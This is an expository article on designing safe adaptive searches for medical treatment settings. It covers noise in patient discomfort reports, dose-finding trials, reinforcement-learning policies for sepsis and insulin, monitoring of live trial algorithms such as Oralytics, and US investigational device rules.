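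Repeated tests on the same person are more useful for designing a search. In *Tampon test measurement properties in women with provoked vestibulodynia*, women with a condition that makes touch at the vaginal entrance painful took the same test three times in close succession, and about a third changed their rating by 2 or more points. This fits a standard deviation in each woman's ratings of about 1 point if the change is the largest difference among the three tests, or 1.5 points if it is the difference between two of them. In *Noxious pressure stimulation demonstrates robust, reliable estimates of brain activity*, people rated painful pressure at 51 out of 100 on average, and their ratings typically varied by 17% of that, or about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale.

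The noise also differs between patients, so an algorithm might estimate it separately for each one. *Short-term variability of chronic musculoskeletal pain* supports this, reporting an ICC of 0.81 between two days for how much a person's ratings varied. But Agostinho, Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Test–retest and interrater reliability of experimental within-subject variability of pain reports*, found only moderate reliability for a similar measure, so one calibration session may not be enough.

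### How many reports a setting needs

Suppose the safety limit is a discomfort of 4 out of 10, and single reports have a standard deviation of 1.5. The algorithm may approve a setting only if a one-sided 95% upper bound on its true discomfort is below 4. After n reports, this bound is

average + 1.645 × 1.5 / √n.

If the reports average exactly the true discomfort, the algorithm needs two reports to approve a setting when that discomfort is 2, and 25 when it is 3.5. But with that many reports, the average will be above the true discomfort about half the time, and the setting will not be approved. The last column of the table gives the number of reports needed for an 80% chance of approval.

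| True discomfort | Reports needed if the average is exactly right | Reports needed for an 80% chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3.0 | 7 | 14 |
| 3.5 | 25 | 56 |
| 3.8 | 153 | 348 |

Certifying a setting near the boundary therefore requires testing it many times. If each test lasts two minutes, 25 reports take 50 minutes, all at a setting the patient finds fairly unpleasant. Less noisy reports would reduce the number needed; for example, a standard deviation of 1 would reduce it from 25 to 11.

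The designer also has to know the noise in advance. If the algorithm had to estimate it from the same two reports, the multiplier would rise from 1.645 to 6.31. With an average of 2 and an estimated standard deviation of 1.5, the upper bound would be 8.7.

The 5% risk of error applies to each setting. To keep the total risk at 5% across 20 settings, the algorithm would need 71 reports instead of 25 for each setting with a true discomfort of 3.5. Checking the bound after every report and stopping as soon as it falls below 4 would also raise the risk, because each check is another chance for a run of low ratings to cause an error.

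A Gaussian process can reduce the number of repetitions because reports at 2.9 and 3.1 mA also inform the estimate at 3.0 mA. This saving depends on the model's assumptions about smoothness. A simpler option is to give up the settings closest to the limit. With five reports per setting, for example, the algorithm would approve only settings with an average discomfort below 2.9. For a patient who already has a tolerable treatment, this is probably the better choice unless the benefit rises steeply near the limit.

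### Errors that repetition does not remove

Averaging works only if the errors in different reports are independent. Suppose a patient's mood shifts all of one day's ratings up or down together, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even with unlimited reports that day, the upper bound for a true discomfort of 3.5 would be 4.3, so the algorithm could not approve the setting from one day's reports. Spreading the reports over several days would help more than adding reports to one session.

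Ratings can also drift as a test is repeated. In *Anti-nociceptive properties of cardiopulmonary baroreceptors in patients with chronic back pain*, 11 healthy volunteers rated ten heat pulses, and their pain ratings fell significantly over the series. This drift is dangerous in a search that gradually raises the current. If ratings fall by 0.1 points per test, then by the sixteenth test the patient will give a 3.5 to a setting that would have scored 5 at the start. The volunteers' ratings fell in much the same way at a second visit, so a setting that seems tolerable at the end of a session may hurt again the next morning.

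A safe search has to move outwards in small steps, so it can't test settings in random order to separate drift in the ratings from the effect of the current. It can instead regularly retest a reference setting. If the rating of that setting has fallen from 3 to 2, the algorithm should treat the other recent ratings as about a point too low.

Patients' expectations can lead them to report false sensations or to hide real discomfort. Nagrale and colleagues note that the people with epilepsy knew the stimulation was on when researchers asked what they felt, which could have produced some false sensations. Mixing in tests with no current, without the patient's knowledge, would show how often this happens. False sensations mostly make a search too cautious. It is more dangerous when a patient who hopes the device will work, or doesn't want to disappoint the staff, says that an unpleasant setting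 is fine, and tests without current can't detect this.

A delayed symptom is hard to trace to one setting. If an algorithm changes the setting every ten minutes and a headache can take an hour to develop, any of the last six settings may have caused it. The cautious response is to suspend all six, but a few unrelated headaches could then remove every setting from the safe set. Nagrale and colleagues write that in psychiatric stimulation, the immediate feelings some changes cause do not consistently predict the long-term result. Outside events also affect mood, so a patient may correctly report feeling worse for reasons unrelated to the stimulator.

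Missing reports are common too. In a large chemotherapy trial, 23 to 29% of patients with a clinician's side-effect record had no matching questionnaire (Filis, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity*). If the patients who feel worst are the least likely to answer, the remaining reports will make the treatment look safer than it is.

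How an algorithm handles missing answers therefore matters. The average score studied by Lee and colleagues runs from 0 to 3 and is valid if at least half the symptoms have an answer. That is reasonable for comparing groups in a trial but would make a poor safety limit. With the eight symptoms used for lung cancer, a patient with the worst possible score on one symptom and none of the others would average 0.38, which is below the 0.71 average for lung cancer patients with good physical function. If the patient left the question about that one symptom blank, the average would be zero. A safety limit should use the worst symptom, and an algorithm should never treat a missing answer as the absence of a symptom.

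Patients cannot notice some harms in themselves. A patient who is becoming manic may feel unusually well and give excellent ratings. A search that maximized reported mood would then move towards the settings that cause mania, and more reports would only strengthen the apparent case for them. Impaired judgement is a similar problem, because the patient needs good judgement to notice it. Protecting patients from these harms requires an objective test or another person, such as a clinician or relative.

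### When the signal is small

Noise in patients' responses also affects how well a search finds benefit. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge reviewed 42 studies of stimulation and drugs to compare the typical size of effects on one person with the variation in that person's responses. The average Cohen's d was 0.418, and about a third of the studies had effects below 0.2. Effects on reaction time were smallest, averaging 0.271, while effects on physiological measures such as brain activity averaged 0.689.

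The true average is probably lower. The review included only statistically significant effects, and used the largest one when a study measured the same outcome in several ways. It mainly covered behaviour and physiology, so it provides little evidence about the noise in reports of discomfort.

A search that compares two settings needs roughly 16/d² readings at each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 90 readings per setting for a d of 0.418 and nearly 1,600 for a d of 0.1.

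In the simulated searches by Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, all five standard methods achieved more than 80% of the possible benefit when d was above 0.3. At 0.2, the best method achieved 70%, and at 0.1, only two of the five did better than choosing settings at random. The methods test too often at the edges of the permitted range because settings there, unlike those in the middle, don't have tested neighbours on every side. In a patient, many of these edge tests would be too weak to help or strong enough to cause side effects. Searches with more edge tests generally did worse, although the number of edge tests explained only about 17% of the variation in performance.

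The remedy described earlier, which removes the model's uncertainty at the edges, more than tripled the benefit at an effect size (d) of 0.1. It helped most early in the search, when it raised the best result across all effect sizes from 0.073 to 0.647 of the possible benefit.

These are large gains, but the simulation favours the modified model. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge designed their virtual patients so that the benefit fell to zero at the safety boundary, and the modified model assumes the same. They acknowledge that the model could not find a best setting on the boundary. Real patients may have one, as in the rigidity study, where the highest frequency allowed worked best. The researchers also gave the search the amount of noise and the safety boundary in advance. At one report a minute, a patient would need 20 hours to complete the search's 1,200 tests.

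Detecting a clearly bad setting is much easier than finding the best of several good ones. If discomfort rises from 2 to 5 and reports have a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect size is 2, nearly five times the average in the review. Patients' reports are therefore better for ruling out settings well over the limit than for locating the limit exactly or fine-tuning the benefit.

### Preferences and categories

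Many people find it easier to say which of two settings feels better than to give each a number. Searches can learn from such answers. Sui and colleagues give a common model, in which the chance that a patient prefers setting A to setting B is

1 / (1 + exp(f(B) − f(A))),

where f is the setting's value to the patient. If A is worth 8 and B is worth 7, the patient chooses A 73% of the time. If they are worth 2 and 1, the result is also 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every setting's value would not change any of the answers. A patient could rank ten settings perfectly without revealing whether all of them are comfortable or all of them are painful.

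This is why StageOpt, the algorithm used in the grip experiment, can learn about benefit from preferences but still needs a safety measure with an absolute threshold. A preference also combines benefit and harm in one answer, so a patient may prefer a setting that relieves more tremor even though its discomfort is above the limit.

One way around this is to have the patient compare each new setting with a reference they have already judged just tolerable. Any setting worse than the reference is over the limit. But the patient has to experience the reference repeatedly, and its effect may change over time. Patients' preferences are also noisy. In the model above, if two settings truly differ by one unit, it would take about 13 comparisons to be reasonably sure which is better.

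Ordered categories give an absolute limit. After each test, the patient could choose between "fine", "unpleasant but acceptable" and "too much", and the safety boundary would be the line between the last two. A statistical model can treat these answers as ranges on an underlying scale of discomfort, without assuming that the ranges are equally wide. But averaging scores from 0 to 10 treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8.

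However, a category contains less information than a number. In the earlier example, with a true discomfort of 3.5 and a limit of 4, about 37% of single reports would be over the limit. If the patient said only whether each test was over the limit, the algorithm would need about 40 answers, instead of 25 scores, to establish that most tests were under it. The extra answers seem worth collecting if patients understand "too much" better than they understand "4 out of 10".

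### Stop buttons and sensors

A stop button protects the patient without any statistics. When the patient presses it, the device should immediately return to a setting known to be tolerable. A false alarm does little harm, so there is no reason to wait for a second report.

It is harder to decide whether the algorithm should also ban the setting permanently. Suppose it bans any setting that the patient reports as over the limit even once, with the limit and noise as before. After five tests of each setting, it will have banned 99% of those with a true discomfort of 4.5, but also 90% of those with a true discomfort of 3.5. This rule protects the patient well, but the permitted range will keep shrinking as testing continues. It might be better for the algorithm to return to the setting only under supervision, and ban it after a second press.

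A button can be too slow for the fast mode of adaptive DBS, in which the current reaches its maximum in a quarter of a second, before most people could react. It is also useless to someone who is asleep, having a seizure or unaware of the harm. Some patients will put up with a lot before they complain, so a setting may still be uncomfortable even if the patient hasn't pressed the button.

Adding a sensor can cover some of these cases. Suppose a single report misses 37% of harmful settings, a sensor misses 20%, and their errors are unrelated. If either one can stop the test, about 7% of harmful settings get through. The sensor also adds false alarms. If the patient's report wrongly rejects 37% of safe settings and the sensor wrongly rejects 10%, together they reject about 43%.

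The benefit is much smaller if both signals fail for the same reason. In spinal stimulation, the target for the nerve response comes from the patient's report of discomfort in the clinic. If the patient understated the discomfort that day, the device will keep the stimulation too high. The best sensor for this purpose measures something the patient can't feel, as the brain recordings did when researchers checked for after-discharges.

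### When clinicians and patients disagree

In cancer treatment, where researchers have compared clinicians' ratings with patients' own most thoroughly, clinicians often record less than patients report. A clinician's rating may therefore not be the better safety signal, even if it might seem more objective. Filis and colleagues compared the two kinds of rating in 1,566 women receiving chemotherapy for breast cancer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.37, depending on the symptom, the treatment group and the time.

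In one group, 144 of 666 patients reported at least some diarrhoea midway through treatment, but clinicians had recorded it in only 49 of those 144. Patients and clinicians still agreed in 82% of cases, because most patients had no diarrhoea according to either. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when clinicians miss most of the people with the symptom.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the reports were compared. Clinicians graded symptoms over the whole previous treatment cycle of two or three weeks, while patients answered about the past week. Clinicians' grades for mucositis, an inflammation of the mouth, were compared with patients' answers about dry mouth, which is a different symptom, and this produced some of the lowest kappas.

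Filis and colleagues report that clinicians rated a symptom as worse than the patient did in fewer than 5% of cases. But in their table of symptoms marked as present or absent, clinicians recorded pain that the patient had not reported in 14% of one group. So the errors are less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests, though clinicians still missed symptoms more often than they recorded ones that patients had not reported.

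Clinicians miss severe symptoms as well as mild ones. *Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* cites an analysis of three randomized trials in which physicians failed to record 41 to 74% of the symptoms patients reported, and 13 to 50% of the severe ones. But patients can't report an abnormal blood test, and they may not notice confusion. A safety limit should therefore be based on the worse of the patient's and the clinician's ratings.

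### Patients' reports in dose-finding trials

Some cancer trials formally use patients' reports to set doses. The continual reassessment method normally fits one curve of toxicity against dose. *Application of the patient-reported outcomes continual reassessment method* (Wages, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that fits two curves, one to clinicians' ratings and one to patients' ratings. For each curve, the method finds the dose whose estimated rate of serious side effects is closest to that curve's target. The next patients receive the lower of the two doses.

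They designed it for a trial of pelvic radiotherapy after surgery for endometrial cancer. The trial compares a course of 15 sessions with one of 10 larger doses, which may cause worse side effects. The target is 20% for severe bowel or urinary side effects graded by clinicians and 55% for patients' reports, which count if the patient scores a bowel symptom at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In a simulated trial that Wages and colleagues use as an illustration, the first six patients produced these estimates:

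| | 15 sessions | 10 sessions | Target | Course chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings | 13% | 22% | 20% | 10 sessions |
| Patients' ratings | 49.7% | 60.4% | 55% | 15 sessions |

The next three patients therefore received the 15-session course, although the clinicians' ratings alone would have kept the trial at 10 sessions. The margin on the patients' curve was only 0.1 points, since 49.7% is 5.3 points from the target and 60.4% is 5.4 points away.

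A target of 55% is high. It came from earlier trials of similar radiotherapy, so it reflects how often patients had these symptoms rather than how often they would accept them. *Understanding the Role of Patient-Reported Outcomes for Decision-Making* notes that researchers have generally developed such methods without patients' input.

Wages and colleagues compared their design with a simple counting rule in 10,000 simulated trials per scenario, each with up to 15 patients. When the 10-session course was exactly at both targets, their design correctly chose it in 53% of trials, compared with 16% for the simple rule. But when 65% of patients would report serious symptoms on the 10-session course, which is above the target, their design still chose that course in 32% of trials, compared with 8% for the simple rule. When both courses were too toxic for patients, their design stopped the trial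 55% of the time, compared with 77% for the simple rule. Wages and colleagues call their design superior, which is fair if the aim is to find the highest tolerable dose, but the simple rule was better at avoiding harm to patients in these last two scenarios.

According to *Advancing patient-centric care*, only 5.3% of 10,372 early cancer trials registered between 2007 and 2020 included patients' reports, mostly as a secondary outcome. In *Illustrative Integration of Patient-Reported Outcomes Version of the Common Terminology Criteria*, Mead-Harvey, Noble and colleagues (2026) review the first four patients in a leukaemia trial to show what a committee deciding on the next dose could learn from these reports. One patient had no severe side effect according to the clinicians, but gave diarrhoea the highest possible frequency score and reported a severely dry mouth that the clinicians had not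 recorded.

Mead-Harvey and colleagues counted a score only if it was worse than the patient's score before treatment, so that existing symptoms were not attributed to the drug. A search for stimulator settings could use the same correction, but only to judge what the stimulation had caused. The next setting should not add to a patient's severe pain, even if the pain was there before stimulation.

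Experts have not agreed on whether patients' reports should formally influence dose decisions or only inform the discussion. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* lists the main obstacles, including getting the reports in time and deciding what score counts as too toxic. A search on a single patient largely avoids delays in reporting because the patient can answer after each test. Setting the toxicity limit is also easier because the designer can ask this patient what they would accept, ideally before the search begins, and doesn't need a threshold that suits everyone.

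## Treatment policies learned from records and from live trials

Many treatments involve a series of decisions, each of which changes the patient's condition at the next. A doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, chooses fluids and drugs again every few hours. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good rules for such sequences, whereas a search for the best stimulator setting usually treats each test as a separate question about the same patient.

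*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses sepsis to explain the main terms. The *state* is a summary of the patient at one moment, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. The *action* is the treatment for the next four hours, chosen from the 25 combinations of five dose levels of fluids and five of blood-pressure drugs. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, here positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. The *policy* is the rule that selects an action for each state, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average total reward.

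Reinforcement learning originally meant learning by trial and error, which in intensive care would involve trying out doses on critically ill people. Developers therefore start by learning from hospital records, which exposes nobody to a new dose. They also use records to estimate how well the new policy would have worked, a method called off-policy evaluation. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2025), testing a policy live is rarely feasible because of the risk to patients.

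### Too few patients who match

Records contain outcomes only for the treatments that clinicians gave. Suppose a new policy recommends one action at each step, and clinicians chose the same action with probability 0.8. Over 10 steps, 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of past treatment courses match the policy throughout, and over 20 steps about 1% do.

Importance sampling, a common method of off-policy evaluation, gives the matching courses extra weight to make up for the missing ones. A course's weight is the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the clinicians' policy. In the 10-step example, each matching course gets a weight of 1/0.107, or 9.3, and the others get zero. Over 20 steps, the weight is 87, so a single unexpected death can change the result considerably.

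Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, but on average only 25 had received exactly what the learned policy recommended. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

Newer methods still have this problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee, 2026) reported an effective sample size of 1.9 for a sepsis policy based on a language model. By this estimate, the 500 weighted patients provided only as much information as 1.9 equally weighted patients would. One patient had about two-thirds of the total weight. Lee also used a method that avoids these weights by fitting a model to all the data, but the model's predictions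 are guesses where clinicians never tried the treatment.

Model-based estimates of how well a treatment policy would perform can be far too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues used a model to evaluate their policy and estimated a reward of about 70 on a scale from −100 to 100. Later rewards counted for less, so the score would have been only about 50 even if every patient had survived after a stay of average length.

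One remedy is to restrict the policy to actions that clinicians took in similar patients. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) did this for sepsis and obtained a larger effective sample size than the comparison methods. The restriction is sensible, but the algorithm can then find only the best of what clinicians already do, and records can't establish that an untried treatment is better.

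### Hidden reasons for clinicians' choices

More records would help with the overlap problem, but not with confounding, which arises when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 10% to 5% in moderately ill patients and from 50% to 40% in severely ill ones. If clinicians give it to 20 of 100 moderately ill patients and 80 of 100 severely ill ones, 33 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 18 of the 100 untreated ones. The drug appears to nearly double the death rate, although it helps both severity groups.

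An algorithm can correct for this if severity is in the record, but not if the clinician judged it from the patient's appearance and didn't record it. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every such factor.

The learned policy also depends on how developers summarize the record. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy from them. When they repeated this with different random starting points for the clustering, the new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices, so a doctor would have little reason to trust any one policy's recommendation.

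### What went wrong in sepsis

The best-known early example is the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that recommended doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Its developers answered critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They saw no sign that their evaluation favoured the least sick patients but acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

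In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favored an option that clinicians had hardly ever tried. On one standard estimator, a policy of never treating anyone scored higher than all the others, because the only patients who matched it had needed neither fluids nor blood-pressure drugs and were at lower risk to begin with.

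*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same problem and omits statistical off-policy evaluation because of it.

A simpler check is to plot deaths against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended, but this should not count as evidence of benefit. A policy passes if deaths are lowest where the difference is zero. Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for random doses and for no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends low doses will pass.

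### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent study concerns septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and may then add the hormone vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to add vasopressin. They derived the rule from 3,608 patients in California and tested it mainly on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

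The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while clinicians had started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. When care matched the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower. If that reduction applied to the whole hospital stay and 40% of patients would otherwise die, about 35% would die.

That would be a large benefit, but the result weakened when Kalimouttou and colleagues changed the analysis:

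| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, one dataset | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Later rewards given less weight (discount factor 0.95) | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not statistically significant |

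A real effect of vasopressin should not depend on whether the analyst divides time into one-hour or two-hour steps. But each change also produces a somewhat different rule, so these results don't prove that the original rule has no benefit.

Confounding could also explain the result. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the data omitted antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. A missing factor that raised both the chance of following the rule and the chance of survival by about 46% could explain the whole association. Randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs are less encouraging than OVISS. Their combined relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval that includes no effect (0.87–1.04).

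Murray and colleagues also criticize the comparison with simpler rules. One of these rules added vasopressin only when norepinephrine reached 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, although some doctors already add it at 0.25. Doing better than a rule that starts vasopressin so late does not show that the complicated method is needed.

### A reward that leaves out harm

The reward in OVISS was based on death, blood pressure, organ failure, blood lactate and the norepinephrine dose. According to Murray and colleagues, a death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1. They warn that many small rewards could add up to more than the penalty for death.

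The discount factor makes this easier than it first appears. At 0.99 per hourly step, a reward loses 1% of its weight for every hour of delay. If the penalty is applied at the time of death, a death at hour 120 subtracts only about 6 points from the total as calculated at the first hour. Seven early reductions in norepinephrine would outweigh it. Murray and colleagues say that all the discount factors tested, down to 0.90, strongly emphasize long-term results, but this seems wrong for hourly steps, because at 0.90 a death two days away has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

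Vasopressin also raises blood pressure, so doctors who add it can usually reduce norepinephrine. The algorithm is therefore rewarded for replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin, whether or not the patient benefits.

The OVISS reward has no separate penalty for some of vasopressin's risks. *Vasopressor Therapy* lists reduced blood flow to the gut, heart and skin, although it suggests that this may be less of a problem in septic shock when the heart is pumping strongly. The reward counts the resulting injuries only if they affect one of its other measures, so a patient could lose skin or part of the bowel without much effect on the score. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* suggests that the approach could reduce deaths without increasing harmful side effects, but OVISS did not measure these injuries.

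In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose learning the reward from clinical narratives, because vital signs and laboratory values often don't show how a patient responded to treatment. This could add some of the missing harms to the reward, but only those that somebody noticed and wrote down.

Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use requires randomized trials first. One trial is testing whether starting vasopressin early helps patients with septic shock. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between starting vasopressin early, when the dose of other blood-pressure drugs is equivalent to 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and starting it later, at 0.4. The main outcome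 is death within 28 days. The trial does not test the OVISS algorithm, but if early vasopressin doesn't help, the case for a rule that gives it to 87% of patients becomes much weaker.

In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) reviewed randomized trials and noted that most studies in the field still develop models instead of testing them prospectively.

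### Insulin doses for hospital patients

Learned insulin dosing has gone further than learned sepsis treatment, with at least one small human trial. Insulin dosing is easier because glucose responds within hours, so the algorithm can learn whether a dose worked without waiting for the patient to die or be discharged.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. It recommends insulin doses for injections, not for a pump. One part predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose, and the other tests doses against those predictions. The second part also learns to imitate clinicians, which keeps its doses within the range they normally use.

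The simulated patient is only moderately accurate, with glucose predictions that were off by an average of 38 mg/dL in the internal test. If it predicts a safe 100 mg/dL, an error of that size could mean the true value is 62 mg/dL, which is hypoglycaemia.

Wang and colleagues next compared the system with 15 doctors on 226 dosing decisions, using an expert panel's doses as the reference. The system's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. These errors measure agreement with experts, not patients' results. Patients whose real doses had been close to the system's recommendations had better glucose control, but the same kind of comparison made random doses look good in sepsis.

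In the final step, 16 patients received treatment guided by the system. Their average daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and none had severe hypoglycaemia or high glucose with ketosis. The patients were blinded, but the trial had no control group. Glucose often improves in hospital with ordinary insulin adjustment, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the system. Because the trial was so small, the true risk of severe hypoglycaemia could still be as high as 17% per patient.

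If doctors can reject a dose, their decisions can hide the algorithm's errors, as supervision can in a search for stimulator settings. Suppose an algorithm recommends a dangerous dose once in 50 decisions and doctors catch nine out of ten of these doses. Patients would then receive a dangerous dose once in 500 decisions, but they would receive one ten times as often if the algorithm acted alone.

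*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a later system trained on data from 5,228 patients. The system's estimated reward was 1.29 points higher than the clinicians' in the hospital data used for internal testing and 0.39 points higher in outside data. The smaller figure is the better guide to how the system would perform in a new hospital, but both figures are estimates from records, and the system did not treat any patients.

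### Algorithms that learn during a trial

Live trials let researchers answer questions that they cannot answer from records, because the algorithm can try both options and record what happens. Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, is a well-documented example. In the trial, 79 people at risk of dental disease each used the app for 70 days, as described in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

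Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a message before the person's usual brushing time. The state included the time of day, recent brushing, recent messages and use of the app. The reward depended on brushing quality, with a deduction if more messages were likely to become a burden. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated one shared model with data from all participants.

It used a form of Thompson sampling, which chooses actions at random but favours those more likely to be best. Suppose the model estimates that a message adds 5 seconds of brushing, with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that the message helps at all is 69%, so basic Thompson sampling sends it 69% of the time. As the evidence becomes clearer, the probability moves towards 0 or 100%.

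The Oralytics researchers set a minimum and maximum probability so that the algorithm always had some chance of choosing each option. In design simulations, these limits were 10% and 90%, according to *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022). *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), which describes a similar app for physical activity, gives two reasons for such limits. They keep the algorithm exploring instead of settling on one policy, and they let researchers evaluate other policies afterwards.

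This solves two of the problems with hospital records. The computer logs the exact probability of each choice, so nobody has to estimate it, and no clinician's unrecorded judgement affects who gets a message. Because each option has at least a 10% probability, the importance weight for one decision can't exceed 10. Long sequences are still a problem, since the product of ten such weights can reach 10 billion. The main Oralytics analysis avoids this by estimating the effect of a single message on the brushing that follows.

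Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had learned anything by rerunning the trial in a simulator where messages had no effect in a chosen situation. In some situations, the real algorithm had learned more than chance could explain. For instance, it learned that an evening message helped people who had been brushing poorly and had received few messages. In another situation, an apparently clear trend was probably due to chance. Everyone in the trial used the algorithm, so these results don't establish that it works better than a fixed schedule of messages.

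### Keeping a live algorithm under control

A learning algorithm can fail for ordinary software reasons. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024), the Oralytics team describes three fallbacks that it planned in advance:

- Each morning, the system prepared a schedule for the full 70 days, so a phone that lost contact could use the last schedule it had received.
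- If the system could not prepare a schedule, it chose each message with a probability of 50%.
- If new data were missing or damaged, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

The trial needed all three. The learning software went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second. They continued to receive messages from their stored schedules.

The team also logged every state, action, reward, probability, random seed and software version so that others could reconstruct each decision, but an engineering fault made the data from 7 of the 79 participants unusable.

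*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives guidelines based on this experience and on MiWaves, a 122-person trial of an app to reduce cannabis use. The guidelines divide problems into three levels. Red problems harm participants' experience or the value of the data, and require immediate action. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green problems only need documentation. Monitoring did not detect an unreasonable number of messages or a probability outside its limits in either trial, but MiWaves ran out of computer memory twice, which crashed the algorithm.

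### Why drugs need stricter rules

These safeguards work for reminders because a wrong message does almost no harm. On the first day of MiWaves, the software lost track of who was in the trial and gave one participant the option meant for another. The team classified the fault as yellow and fixed it within a day. With insulin, the same fault would give a patient someone else's dose, which could be fatal before anyone fixed it.

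A minimum probability is just as unsuitable if it applies to every dose. With a 10% minimum, an algorithm would still choose an action it predicts will be harmful about 14 times in 140 decisions. If its software fails, a drug system also could not choose a treatment at random, or follow a schedule prepared weeks earlier for a patient whose condition has since changed. It would need to return to a treatment that a clinician has recently confirmed as safe for that patient, and alert someone.

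Weekly updates would also be too slow. If a dose started causing harm on a Monday, an algorithm that makes two decisions a day could repeat it about a dozen times before learning from the result. A model shared by all patients could also keep recommending a drug that helps most people but injures a few. In the Oralytics simulator, the shared model did better than separate ones by about a third of a second of brushing, but the researchers had built the simulator so that a message could never make brushing worse. That assumption is reasonable for toothbrushing, but a drug simulator built the same way could not reveal harm.

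In their 2024 paper on monitoring, Trella and colleagues note that when an action can have side effects, as a drug can, the patient's current state restricts which actions the algorithm may choose. The algorithm then chooses at random only among treatments that are acceptable for that patient, and every other treatment has a probability of zero. Researchers will learn nothing from the trial about the excluded treatments, but they can still compare doses that doctors would reasonably choose between.

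## What regulators require before an algorithm may explore on people

An app that sends toothbrushing reminders usually needs only an ethics board's approval, but an algorithm that tries untested settings on a brain implant generally needs a regulator's permission too.

Suppose a university team has written a program that searches for the DBS settings that best control tremor. It runs on a tablet in the clinic and sends each setting to a stimulator that is already on the market. A watch measures the tremor, the patient rates discomfort after every test, and the program learns from those ratings which settings it may try. The team wants to try the program on ten people in the United States, with about 20 tests each.

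Before an algorithm may explore on people, it needs an investigational device exemption (IDE), the US permission to use an unapproved device on people in a clinical study. eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), part 812 of title 21 of the federal regulations, sets the rules. The details below follow the text in force in July 2026.

### Deciding whether the risk is significant

An investigational device is a significant-risk device if it could seriously endanger a participant's health, safety or welfare. The typical kinds listed in Part 812 are implants, devices that support life, and devices of substantial importance in treating disease, but any other device with the same potential for serious harm also qualifies.

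The decision about the device's risk determines who reviews the study. With a nonsignificant-risk device, the team needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the US name for a research ethics board, and must follow rules on consent, monitoring and records. With a significant-risk device, FDA must also approve the study. The sponsor, here the university, makes the first decision about risk, but the IRB can disagree, and FDA can require an application regardless of what either decides.

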